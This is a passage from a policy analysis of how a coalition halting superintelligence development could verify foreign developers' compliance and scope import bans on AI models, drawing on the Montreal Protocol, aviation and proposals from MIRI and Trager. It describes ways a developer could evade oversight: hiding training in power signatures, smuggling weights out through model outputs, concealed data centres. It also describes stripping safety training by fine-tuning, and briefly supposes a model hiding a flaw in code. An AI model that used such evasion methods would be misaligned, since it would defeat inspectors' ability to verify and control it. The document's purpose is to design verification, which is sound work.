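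Research is much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is too few to appear in the register. He lists 28 possible verification methods, some not ready for use. For organisations that inspectors know about, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. For secret projects, he relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. He suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the American financial regulator does. It pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

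One of Scher's methods is to test a developer's new models for improvements that its declared training doesn't explain. This suits an import ban especially well, because the coalition will already have access to the models the developer wants to sell there. A surprising score can't prove a violation, since nobody can predict well how capable a model a given training run will produce, but inspectors can use it to decide what to investigate.

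### Granting, suspending and restoring status

Neither MIRI's draft nor its commentary has a procedure for certifying outsiders, but the draft's deadlines would be a good start. A developer could apply by submitting its chip register and opening its sites. The exemption could then last 90 days, until the next register is due, and lapse unless inspectors renew it. Expiry by default is useful because a popular supplier could lose its exemption without members having to agree to punish it.

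For suspected violations, the draft gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The whole executive council, initially the United States and China, must then agree to a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A coalition certifying outsiders can be stricter and suspend anyone who refuses entry. It should still rely mostly on routine visits. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to request short-notice challenge inspections.

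How a suspended developer regains its exemption should depend on what it did wrong. A developer that missed the deadline for its register can return to the market once it files, but one that trained an illegal model still has the weights after it stops. MIRI's draft lets forcible measures against a violator end once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, or once the violator verifiably gives up or destroys its chips. It also requires whoever takes such measures to publish the conditions for ending them. A coalition could set and publish similar conditions for ending suspensions, but it should permanently bar the illegal model and anything derived from it from the market, because no inspector can prove that every copy is gone.

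### Certifying states: the Trager proposal

The coalition must also decide whether to certify whole states or single firms. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, chose states. They proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
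2. Each state puts the standards into law and supervises its own developers. The authors suggest licences for models above roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.
3. The organisation examines whether the state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them, and then certifies the state or refuses.
4. Participating states bar goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs there.
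5. After some lead time, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every government would prefer the others to bear the cost. If a certified country kept buying AI from an uncertified one because it was cheap, it would lose its own certificate under step 5, and its AI companies would lose access to every participating market. Enforcement would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version needs more political will at the start. If a major market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could return to voluntary enforcement or collapse.

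The main reason given for certifying states is secrecy. International inspectors inside a leading laboratory could learn how to build its models and pass this on. If the national regulator inspects the laboratory instead, the methods stay in the country. A small state without such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but would punish violations itself.

The drawback is that the organisation then depends on a government's account of its own industry. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He compared the agency's inspections of nuclear sites to lift inspections, and observed that a notice saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible.

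The proposal also needs two changes before it can support a halt. Its standards would license large training runs, so the coalition would have to replace the licences with halt obligations. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army trained a superintelligence. Verified halt status for a state therefore has to include military and intelligence projects, although these are the projects that states are least willing to open to foreign inspectors.

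### How the Montreal Protocol exempts outsiders

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has an exemption of this kind. Its trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, require members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Paragraph 8 allows the trade if a meeting of the members determines that the non-member is "in full compliance" with the limits and with "this Article", and the non-member has submitted data to show it.

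"This Article" refers to Article 4, the trade ban itself, so an exempted state must also restrict its trade with other non-members. This has much the same effect as step 5 of the Trager proposal, though the treaty was drafted 36 years earlier. The exemption is optional, since trade "may be permitted", and only a state can qualify. A chemical company that stopped production would get no exemption if its country had not stopped too.

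Paragraph 9 treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-member for that chemical. A coalition could apply the same rule to its training limits. If it lowered a limit and one member refused to accept the change, that member would count as a non-member for models between the old limit and the new one.

Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic position complicates membership in an AI agreement.

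### Aviation, where regulators judge both states and firms

The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a country's aviation authority meets international standards. As Trager and colleagues point out, the programme examines the country's ability to oversee airlines rather than the airlines themselves. If the country falls short, the agency can stop its airlines from operating in the United States, but it often imposes a milder restriction. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US routes but could not add new ones until the agency restored the rating in 2023.

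The European Union's air safety list can bar a single airline or every airline that a country's authority oversees. In 2007 the EU barred all Indonesian airlines. Two years later it readmitted four of them, including the national carrier, Garuda, and in 2018 it cleared the rest.

A coalition could suspend a hosted AI service in stages, refusing new models and new customers first. It could also bar a state's developers by default and readmit those that prove they have halted. But evidence would be harder to gather than in aviation, because inspectors can board a foreign airliner when it lands in Europe, whereas a foreign developer trains its models in its own country.

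### The case for certifying single firms, and the host state's veto

One laboratory could decide to halt this month, while getting every developer in the United States or China to halt, along with the government's own projects, could take years. If the coalition certified only states, the laboratory would lose its coalition customers because of what its competitors and its government were doing. Certifying individual firms would let it keep those customers and would give inspectors access to an industry they could otherwise study only from outside.

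However, a firm can't give inspectors everything they need, because the host government must grant their visas and legal permission to work. Even the IAEA operates only with the consent of the states it inspects. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so an American laboratory might need a government licence before showing its training code to a foreign inspector. The host government may have real security reasons to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how states could make binding AI commitments, describes the general problem that monitoring close enough to prove compliance also risks revealing secrets.

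Even if the firm is honest throughout, the host government can also change its mind. It could take over the firm's data centres, move its engineers to a state project or expel the inspectors, as easily as Washington ordered foreigners barred from Anthropic's models. By then, sales in the coalition would have helped pay for the chips and staff that the government took over.

Some safeguards would reveal that a government had compelled a firm, but would not prevent the compulsion. The coalition can ask the host government for a written promise not to interfere, as part of an arrangement like Taiwan's. It can end a firm's exemption as soon as inspectors lose access. It should also require the whole corporate group to halt and any data centres the firm rents to open their records. Otherwise, a laboratory could train its large models through a sister company.

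### A willing firm in an unwilling state

A firm that inspectors can't visit can train its models in a place they can inspect. MIRI's draft generally denies AI chips to non-members, but it doesn't stop them from renting chips that stay in member states. The treaty commentary on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains that inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, and that the coalition could cut off access if necessary.

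For example, a start-up in a non-member country could rent a data centre in a member country and submit its code and data before each training run. Inspectors would approve the run, monitor the chips, and record a hash of the finished model's weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them. Customs officials or a cloud company could later compute the hash of the product on sale to confirm that it was the same model. An update would need another monitored run and a new hash.

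This proves where one model came from but not that the firm has halted, because the firm may own chips at home that the coalition cannot see. The route therefore works best for firms that rent all their computing power. A leading American laboratory with enormous data centres in the United States could train a harmless model in a member country and a superintelligence at home. The coalition could still admit the harmless model, but it should call this model approval rather than verified halt status, or the laboratory will advertise a halt it hasn't made.

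The home government may object here too by forbidding the firm to take its code abroad. But it has less control over a start-up that does most of its work in a member country, and it has no control over the inspectors.

### Which verification methods work

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods for monitoring and controlling AI chips. The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines some of these ratings with results from later in 2026.

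| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Visiting a data centre and checking its chips | Usable now |
| Reading cloud companies' customer and billing records | Usable now |
| Keeping a register of chips and checking their location by signal delay | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Detecting hidden training from a site's power use | Promising tests |
| Recording all data that leaves a data centre | Design with a known gap |
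| Counting operations on the chip, or proving cryptographically how a model was trained | Needs research |
| Requiring several governments to unlock each training run | Speculative |

Power measurement has advanced quickly. In April, Ansari could find no systematic tests of whether software that recognises AI training still works when the developer tries to disguise the training. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a power meter, placed outside the chips, that detects the regular rhythm of training. Within a day, it caught most runs hidden in ordinary work serving customers. It missed about one run in seven after a day when the developer used the best disguise, but that disguise required 93% more compute for the same result. A long illegal run would therefore be expensive and likely to be caught, at least if all the chips worked in step, as they did in the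 study.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check whether a chip is running its declared task by measuring the electric current it draws. The measurements come from an NVIDIA H200, so inspectors still need to find out whether the method works across a data centre with several kinds of chip.

Inspectors also need to know that nobody is smuggling out model weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would hash all traffic leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later demand an explanation for any of it. The design should work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, using equipment already on sale. But a developer could still hide data in a model's ordinary answers, at up to tens of megabits a second. At 20 megabits a second, it would take less than five days to send out one terabyte,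 enough to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

Counters built into the chips would make many visits unnecessary. Ansari relays an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. If chip companies started now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034. Until then, verifying a halt mostly depends on people on site, and the host state has to give them access.

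### How often a certificate would be wrong

Even good monitoring of declared chips is no help if the developer also has undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 or more H100s, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much more ordinary, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if its owner tried to hide it.

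MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP makes this a serious problem. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about three days, 1,000 in a month and 100 in less than ten months. A developer could break the limit several times between two quarterly registers, at a site that satellites would probably miss. The same sites would need a hundred times as long to break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make that limit much easier to verify, but it would allow far more dangerous training.

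Sales records help narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a small share of the total but enough for many illegal runs.

Certifiers may also have an incentive to overlook violations. If half the banks in the coalition depend on one foreign supplier, finance ministries will press the inspectors to renew its certificate. A false certificate would do more harm than no certificate, because members would stop looking for violations and might lift other sanctions. The coalition can reduce this pressure by keeping inspectors independent of trade and finance ministries and publishing the inspectors' reasons. It should also make clear that a certificate means only that inspectors with a stated level of access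 found no violation.

### What inspections would cost

Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. By comparison, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. If each data centre had two resident inspectors, as American nuclear power plants do, the coalition would need at most about 2,650 inspectors. The real number could be much lower, because many of these sites do little AI work and only those of members and applicants would need inspectors.

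Lowering the threshold to 100 H100s would bring in 10,000 to 30,000 sites and require up to 60,000 inspectors. That is probably unaffordable, and the threshold would still be above MIRI's limit of 16. For small sites, the coalition would have to rely on sales records, remote measurements and surprise visits. It could charge applicants for inspections, but a flat fee would barely affect a large laboratory and could exclude a university spin-off.

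### Does an exemption weaken the reason to join?

A state that can sell to the coalition without joining has one less reason to join. By staying out, it would also avoid contributing to the budget and helping with sanctions. If enough states chose this, a few members would be paying for certificates that many non-members use.

Whether to grant exemptions depends partly on what the trade rules are for. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim of its trade rules was to attract as many members as possible or to stop the industry from moving to non-members, with wider membership as a side effect. Exemptions should worry anyone who holds the first view, but under the second, an outside state that keeps all the limits is no longer a problem.

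A coalition formed to prevent superintelligence is more like the second group. A state that halts all its developers, admits inspectors and closes its own market to those who haven't halted already does most of what a member does. The coalition can still reserve some benefits for full members, such as a vote on the limits and the right to buy AI chips. MIRI's draft presumes that members will refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and for many governments access to chips would matter more than access to the market for AI services.

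The objection is stronger against exemptions for single firms. If the largest laboratory in a country halts and keeps its foreign customers, its government loses less from the ban and can let the other laboratories continue. Trager and colleagues also warn that judging foreign firms directly could make certification less valuable to states and would be controversial, because it extends a country's laws beyond its borders. The coalition could limit each firm's exemption to a few years and renew it only if the host government has started to negotiate. But that would punish a compliant laboratory for its government's refusal, which firm-level exemptions were supposed to avoid.

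## Deciding how far the ban reaches into products and software

Applying one of these tests gives officials a list of barred models. The drafter then has to decide how far the ban should extend to products and software built with those models.

A ban on the Chinese company Moonshot AI's models could cover only its hosted service, or it could extend to the weights the company publishes, to products built on its models, or to software written with those products. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If a programmer used Cursor to write a booking system for a hospital, the broadest ban would cover that system too.

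### Four depths

| Depth | Who has to comply | What they have to know | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Foreign providers and firms that resell access | Where each customer is | Anything that sends requests to the provider |
| Downloadable weights | Sharing websites, cloud companies, perhaps every user | Whether a file is the barred model or an altered copy | New downloads, and existing copies if the ban covers use |
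| Products that contain the model | Every seller and importer of software or smart devices | Which models all their suppliers use | Coding tools, support desks, some cars and appliances |
| Goods or code made with its help | Nearly every business that sells in the coalition | Which tools each worker and contractor used | Potentially most software and many physical goods |

A service ban is the easiest to obey, because the provider knows roughly where its customers are and can refuse those inside the coalition. The ban should be based on customers' location, since their nationality is much harder to check. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) confirms that the difficulty of checking nationality was why Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. Some customers will disguise their location or buy through a middleman,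 so the clause should also bind companies inside the coalition that resell access.

But a service ban does not cover people who run the weights themselves. Airbnb, for example, runs altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and a US ban on Alibaba's hosted service would not have affected that use.

The reach of a ban on model weights depends largely on its verb. "Offer" binds websites and cloud companies, "download" adds engineers and students, and "use" or "possess" covers every copy already on a disk. Those who must comply also need to be able to recognise a banned model. A hash identifies only exact copies, and people often alter these models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one official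 more than eight working years. The count excludes models that companies never publish, such as Composer 2.

A product ban needs a careful definition of "contain". The Airbnb app on a customer's phone contains no Qwen model, but it sends the customer's questions to a server that runs one. To cover the app, the ban would have to say "contains or relies on", which would take in a great many products and services. The House Homeland Security Committee lists some everyday jobs AI already does: a pharmacy's text about a prescription, a chatbot that rebooks a trip, an app's estimate of when dinner will arrive. Few of the companies that send such messages could name every model their suppliers use.

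A ban on goods made with a model's help would cover a hospital booking system if the model helped write its code. Code carries no reliable trace of the tool that wrote it, so the seller would have to ask every programmer and contractor, and whoever wrote any free code they borrowed, whether they used the model. Derivative clauses that cover distillation are a narrower version of this ban, because a distilled model is made with the original's help but contains none of its weights. Those clauses concern a few hundred developers rather than the whole economy.

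### The Montreal Protocol's three tiers

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had the same choice to make about chemicals. Article 4 of the original treaty, which UNEP publishes, set three deadlines for imports from non-members:

1. **Controlled substances**, such as the CFCs then common in fridges and spray cans. Members had to ban these within a year of the treaty taking effect.
2. **Products containing them.** Members had three years to draw up a list, and then a year after the list took effect to ban what was on it.
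3. **Products made with them but not containing them.** Members had five years to decide whether a ban was feasible at all.

The ban on the substances began in 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The product list took effect in May 1992. UNEP's *Annex D* (1991) lists only vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastics and foams. It exempted medical aerosols and people's household belongings. Under the American rule that applied the list, reproduced by FindLaw, tariff codes were only a starting point, and someone still had to check whether a product contained the chemicals.

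The members asked an expert panel about banning products made with the chemicals, and it reported in 1993. Manufacturers were using CFCs to make goods ranging from electronics to flash-frozen food. Laboratories could detect traces in some products at great expense, but no traces remained in others, such as electronics made with CFC solvents. The panel concluded that the cost of detecting such small amounts greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members agreed, and UNEP's *Decision V/17* records that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asks the panel to review the question regularly. Four years later, the OECD thought it unlikely that members would ever activate this tier.

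The treaty's parties also lost interest in extending the ban to products. They never drew up product lists for chemicals added later, partly because those chemicals would be gone before a ban could start and partly because the main producers had joined by then. A coalition of middle powers can't count on the main AI producers joining, since they may stay outside for years.

The panel's reasoning applies at least as strongly to code and goods made with AI. The product tier is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. An inspector can test a fridge for CFCs because they are inside it, but many AI products only send requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Someone may recognise the model from its behaviour. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model because an independent developer identified it. But Cursor is a prominent product with technically skilled users, and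 few people will examine a hotel's booking assistant as closely.

The coalition could copy the short list. Its own list might cover coding tools, general assistants and customer-service agents, and leave out dishwashers and cars until someone shows that they matter. The coalition should probably not copy the five-year timetable, because AI changes too quickly.

For chemicals, the third tier had little benefit because each product had used so little of the chemical. But a single piece of code written by AI could do great harm if the model was good enough to hide a flaw from reviewers. The coalition could therefore require suppliers of a few systems, such as power grid controls, to record which models they used during development. The rule would cover only a few systems because the coalition can inspect a dozen suppliers of grid software but not every company that sells software.

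### What the House committees found inside three companies

The best evidence on how foreign models spread through ordinary businesses comes from the House committees' investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees chose the three companies as illustrations and did not accuse them of breaking any law, at least in the first 20 or so pages of their 50-page report.

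At Airbnb, one Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. This count excludes models that cost less, so the number in use could be much higher.

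Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so this use would not appear in trade statistics or company accounts. A ban on such use would also not directly reduce the developers' sales. This may change, because the committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. The most useful one for a product ban is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, which suppliers would pass along with it. A coalition would need something like this to enforce a product ban. The list works only if every supplier in the chain is honest, but it makes a company liable if it lies. The coalition could also use it to work out how much a ban would cost before imposing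 one.

### How much already runs on Chinese models

Several groups measure the use of open-weight models in different ways. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads, derivatives and traffic. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts new Hugging Face repositories, which are pages where people post models, altered copies and datasets. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers choose for their papers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports one week of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models.

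| What the source counts | Chinese share | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the leading open-model site | 41% | Year before the House report | Bot Mutiny, from the House report |
| New derivatives of open models | 70% | February 2026 | *The ATOM Report* |
| New Hugging Face repositories of all kinds | 43–51% | Quarterly, since mid-2025 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
| OpenRouter tokens, open models only | Over 70% | Early 2026 | *The ATOM Report* |
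| OpenRouter tokens, all models | At least 53% | 16–22 November 2026 | Yicai Global |
| Open-weight models in papers that use one model family | 60.5% | 2026 | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

The 53% is a minimum because it includes only the six Chinese models among the nine most used. Those six processed 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens. Models outside the top nine processed about 80 trillion more, but the figures don't include their origin. OpenRouter's data probably overstate the Chinese share of the wider market, since the service attracts developers who look for low prices. The data also leave out companies such as Airbnb that run the weights themselves, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

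The number of tokens isn't a good guide to their value, either. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site China.org.cn, reports that OpenRouter's customers spend the most on writing software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Customers seem to use cheap Chinese models for bulk work and pay for American ones when quality matters.

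### Measuring the collateral damage

The damage from a ban depends on how much harmless work stops and how long it takes to replace the model, so a high share of downloads does not mean that a ban would do a lot of damage. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most others almost immediately. If other companies are similar, most of the harm from a ban on Chinese models would come from a small number of deeply embedded uses.

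The depth of the ban then determines how many of these uses it affects. A ban on Chinese hosted services would not have affected any of the Airbnb or DoorDash uses that the committees describe. A ban on using the weights would have stopped Airbnb's assistant and summaries and all 25 of DoorDash's model families. A product ban would also have taken Composer 2 away from programmers who didn't know it was partly Chinese. As far as anyone has reported, none of these uses brings superintelligence closer, so stopping them would be collateral damage.

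Governments should expect companies to exaggerate such losses. Before the Montreal Protocol, American industries had more than $128 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs, and they all argued that no acceptable, economically viable alternatives existed. A later review quoted by the OECD found that many of them eliminated CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. Companies would likewise have plenty of substitutes for banned Chinese models as long as American ones stay on sale. The comparison is less encouraging for a ban on the world's best models, because the coalition doesn't want anyone to build substitutes for them.

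### A ban on American AI by a coalition without the United States

Leicht has made the fullest case that middle powers can't do without imported AI. He argues that small differences in quality will matter a lot once everyone uses AI. He expects companies with weaker models to lose business to foreign rivals, and governments to receive more AI-written filings and legal challenges than they can process without good AI of their own. He also expects criminals and hostile states to attack with stolen or nearly leading models, and defenders with worse ones to fall behind. Leicht admits that this is uncertain and that not every task needs the best model, but he thinks these harms are likely enough that no responsible government should give up access.

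He also thinks that middle powers have no chance of building such models. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. Developers such as Mistral and Cohere can follow the leaders at a distance, so they are useful as a fallback.

Members of a halt coalition would be in a worse position than Leicht describes, because they would have promised not to train large models. If they adopted MIRI's limits and then lost access to American AI, they could not build their own equivalent, even if they had the money. They would have to rely on existing models.

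How much members would lose depends mainly on whether Chinese models stay legal. If they do, members can replace American services with Chinese weights, with some loss of quality for the most demanding work. If the United States and China are both outside the agreement and the ban covers both, members would be left with their own developers' models and perhaps copies of foreign models they had already downloaded.

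They would also need computers to run the replacements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Everyone else shares the remaining tenth, and a coalition would have only part of that. Today a bank in a middle power can send its requests to a data centre in Virginia. If every bank, hospital and ministry in the coalition had to move that work to data centres inside the coalition in the same few months, they would probably not have enough chips. DoorDash's six months is therefore too optimistic for a whole economy, and a year or two seems more realistic for embedded uses.

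Washington's order in June 2026 caused an outcry even though it covered only two new models and customers could fall back on older ones. The EU's head of technology policy called it "another wake-up call". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Some of these projects would make a ban easier to bear, but others might need training runs that a halt would forbid.

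A coalition could spread the loss over time by admitting American models released before a certain date and barring later ones. Nobody would lose anything on the first day, but members would fall behind quickly if progress outside continued, because the length of task that leading models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year. American companies also retire old hosted models when they release new ones, so the coalition would need contracts that keep the old versions running, preferably on servers inside a member country. Leicht wants governments to negotiate such long-term supply agreements anyway, as insurance against an American cut-off.

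His point about attackers is the hardest to answer, since a criminal abroad will ignore the coalition's ban. The coalition could partly address this by letting a few security agencies and the operators of critical systems keep using the best foreign models for defence, under supervision.

### Why nobody can recall the existing copies

A downloaded model runs without contact with its developer, even on a computer with no internet connection. One Chinese military project called for models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet, according to IANS. If a developer later changes the model's licence or withdraws the model, the change affects only later versions.

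By March 2026, people had downloaded open models 2.04 billion times, six times the total of a year before, according to *The ATOM Report*. Many of these downloads were surely repeats, but nobody knows where all the copies are. Volunteers also repackage popular models and post them again, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found the same accounts doing this with both Chinese and Western models. These copies remain even if a website takes down the original. Most large companies would obey a regulator's order to delete their copies, but the regulator couldn't search every laptop for the rest.

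American policy offers two models for dealing with foreign technology already in use. Congress paid to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The government did not restrict new foreign-made drone models and components until December 2025, when police forces, farmers and power companies were already widely using drones made by DJI.

A **ban on new releases only** follows the drone example. It costs businesses little, and officials have to watch a few dozen releases a year instead of millions of copies. The drafter has to say whether an altered version of an old model counts as new. If no altered version counts, companies can keep improving old models indefinitely, but if every altered version counts, they can't even fix faults. A limit on further training would separate fixes from improvements, and MIRI's cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is one candidate. The cut-off should be the day the coalition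 announces the ban, or people will download whatever they can before it starts.

A **wind-down period** lets existing users continue for a while and then requires them to stop. Six months would be enough for the slowest case at DoorDash, but not for a whole economy replacing American services. The Montreal Protocol included a wind-down period for HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs for a time. It allowed developed countries to keep using 0.5% of the original amount between 2020 and 2030 to service old fridges and air conditioners. Members also left recycled chemicals outside the limits, and smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones. To prevent the same trick with AI, the coalition could have companies register the hashes of their old models before the cut-off date. An inspector who found an unregistered model would then know that it was either new or altered.

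An **exemption for research** would matter to many researchers. Among 2026 papers on language models that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and 60.5% of those were Chinese, so roughly 27% of these papers relied on a Chinese open-weight model. The Montreal Protocol exempted essential laboratory uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. A halt coalition has to be more careful because it also wants to stop research into better training methods, so it should exempt named projects rather than universities in general.

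An **exemption for security testing** is easier to justify. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banks elsewhere will want to test their own systems with that tool before an attacker uses it on them. Without an exemption, a ban could stop them from running the model even though attackers would still have it.

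An exemption for small models would keep most translation apps and simple chatbots out of the ban. By the usual formula, a model with 7 billion parameters stays below 10²⁴ FLOP if its developer trains it on fewer than about 24 trillion tokens. The exemption would be less help to a company like Anysphere, which needs a large base model to compete.

For most models, banning new releases, with these exemptions, seems best. Forced deletion takes old models away from hospitals and delivery companies while criminals keep theirs, so it does little for exclusion. Deletion makes more sense for power grids and other critical systems, where a hidden flaw in a model could be disastrous no matter who uses it.

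### Can restricting open weights make people less safe?

Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, expects that if a government restricts open models without offering a replacement, people will use them secretly, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers that no Western regulator supervises. Auditors who could see some of this activity would then see almost none of it. The loss is greatest in poorer countries, which can't train their own models and often have no suitable cloud services nearby.

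He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. He also points out that closed models have weak safeguards. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A ban on open weights would not have prevented this.

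The survey shows that employees break rules, which is a good reason to expect leaks. But it covers public AI tools in general and doesn't show that use grows or becomes more dangerous after a ban. Large companies have lawyers and auditors and would mostly comply. The experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo is better evidence, although OpenAI can close an account or withdraw the customisation service once it notices the abuse, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. Testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, and anyone who has done the same can keep the modified model for good. Gomes himself accepts that the openness that helps poorer countries also lets people remove the safeguards.

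He mainly argues against restrictions that come without an alternative. He expects a larger share of users to stay where auditors can see them if the government also offers subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A coalition could offer such access to models it has approved, but it would have to find the computing power. Gomes would rather leave the weights open and have the chips themselves verify what they run, but chips with the necessary features are still years away.

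The dispute may matter less for future models than for existing ones. Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*), and the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. If that happens, the coalition still couldn't recall the weights already released, but those would become outdated, and the most dangerous new models would be hosted services that a provider can switch off.

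## Checking what each scope rewards outside developers for doing

A foreign developer that loses customers to a ban will look for the cheapest way to win them back, or decide they aren't worth the trouble. The ban's scope largely determines whether halting is the developer's most profitable option, and a drafter can estimate this before choosing a scope.

### An invented developer

The figures in this example are invented. A developer in a non-member country earns 100 a year, 40 of it from customers in the coalition. Halting would cost it 25 a year, because inspections cost money and some customers elsewhere would switch to rivals that still train large models.

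An origin ban takes away the 40 whatever the developer does. The developer earns 60 if it carries on training large models. If it halts alone, it still loses the 40 because its country is still a non-member, and it also bears the cost of halting, so it earns 35.

A threshold on products sold lets the developer keep selling small models in the coalition. Suppose these bring in 20 of the 40. The developer earns 80 while it trains large models for customers elsewhere. If it halts, it earns 75, assuming it moves all its engineers to small models and wins back the other 20. That assumption is generous, and if the developer doesn't win back the 20, it earns only 55 by halting.

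If the coalition instead lifts the ban for any developer with verified halt status, the developer earns 60 by carrying on and 75 by halting.

| Scope | Carries on | Halts alone | Gain from halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin ban | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| Threshold on products sold | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Ban lifted by verified halt status | 60 | 75 | +15 |

The result depends on the numbers. Let S be the developer's sales in the coalition, K the part it keeps by selling small models, and H the cost of halting. The gain from halting is:

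- −H under the origin ban;
- S − K − H under the threshold;
- S − H when verified halt status lifts the ban.

A developer never gains by halting alone under the origin ban. It gains under the threshold if H, the cost of halting, is below 20, and with the exemption for verified halts if H is below 40. If H were 45, the developer would earn 55 by halting with the exemption and 60 by carrying on, so it would still do better to carry on.

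A threshold on products does not reward a developer for halting training, because officials check what the developer sells. The training they fear happens elsewhere and may never lead to a product in their market. An origin ban ends only when the developer's state joins the coalition, so it gives the developer a reason to lobby its government but no reason to stop on its own. Only the test on conduct rewards the developer for halting, which is what the coalition wants. A threshold's failure to reward a halt does not matter if the drafter only wants to keep dangerous models out.

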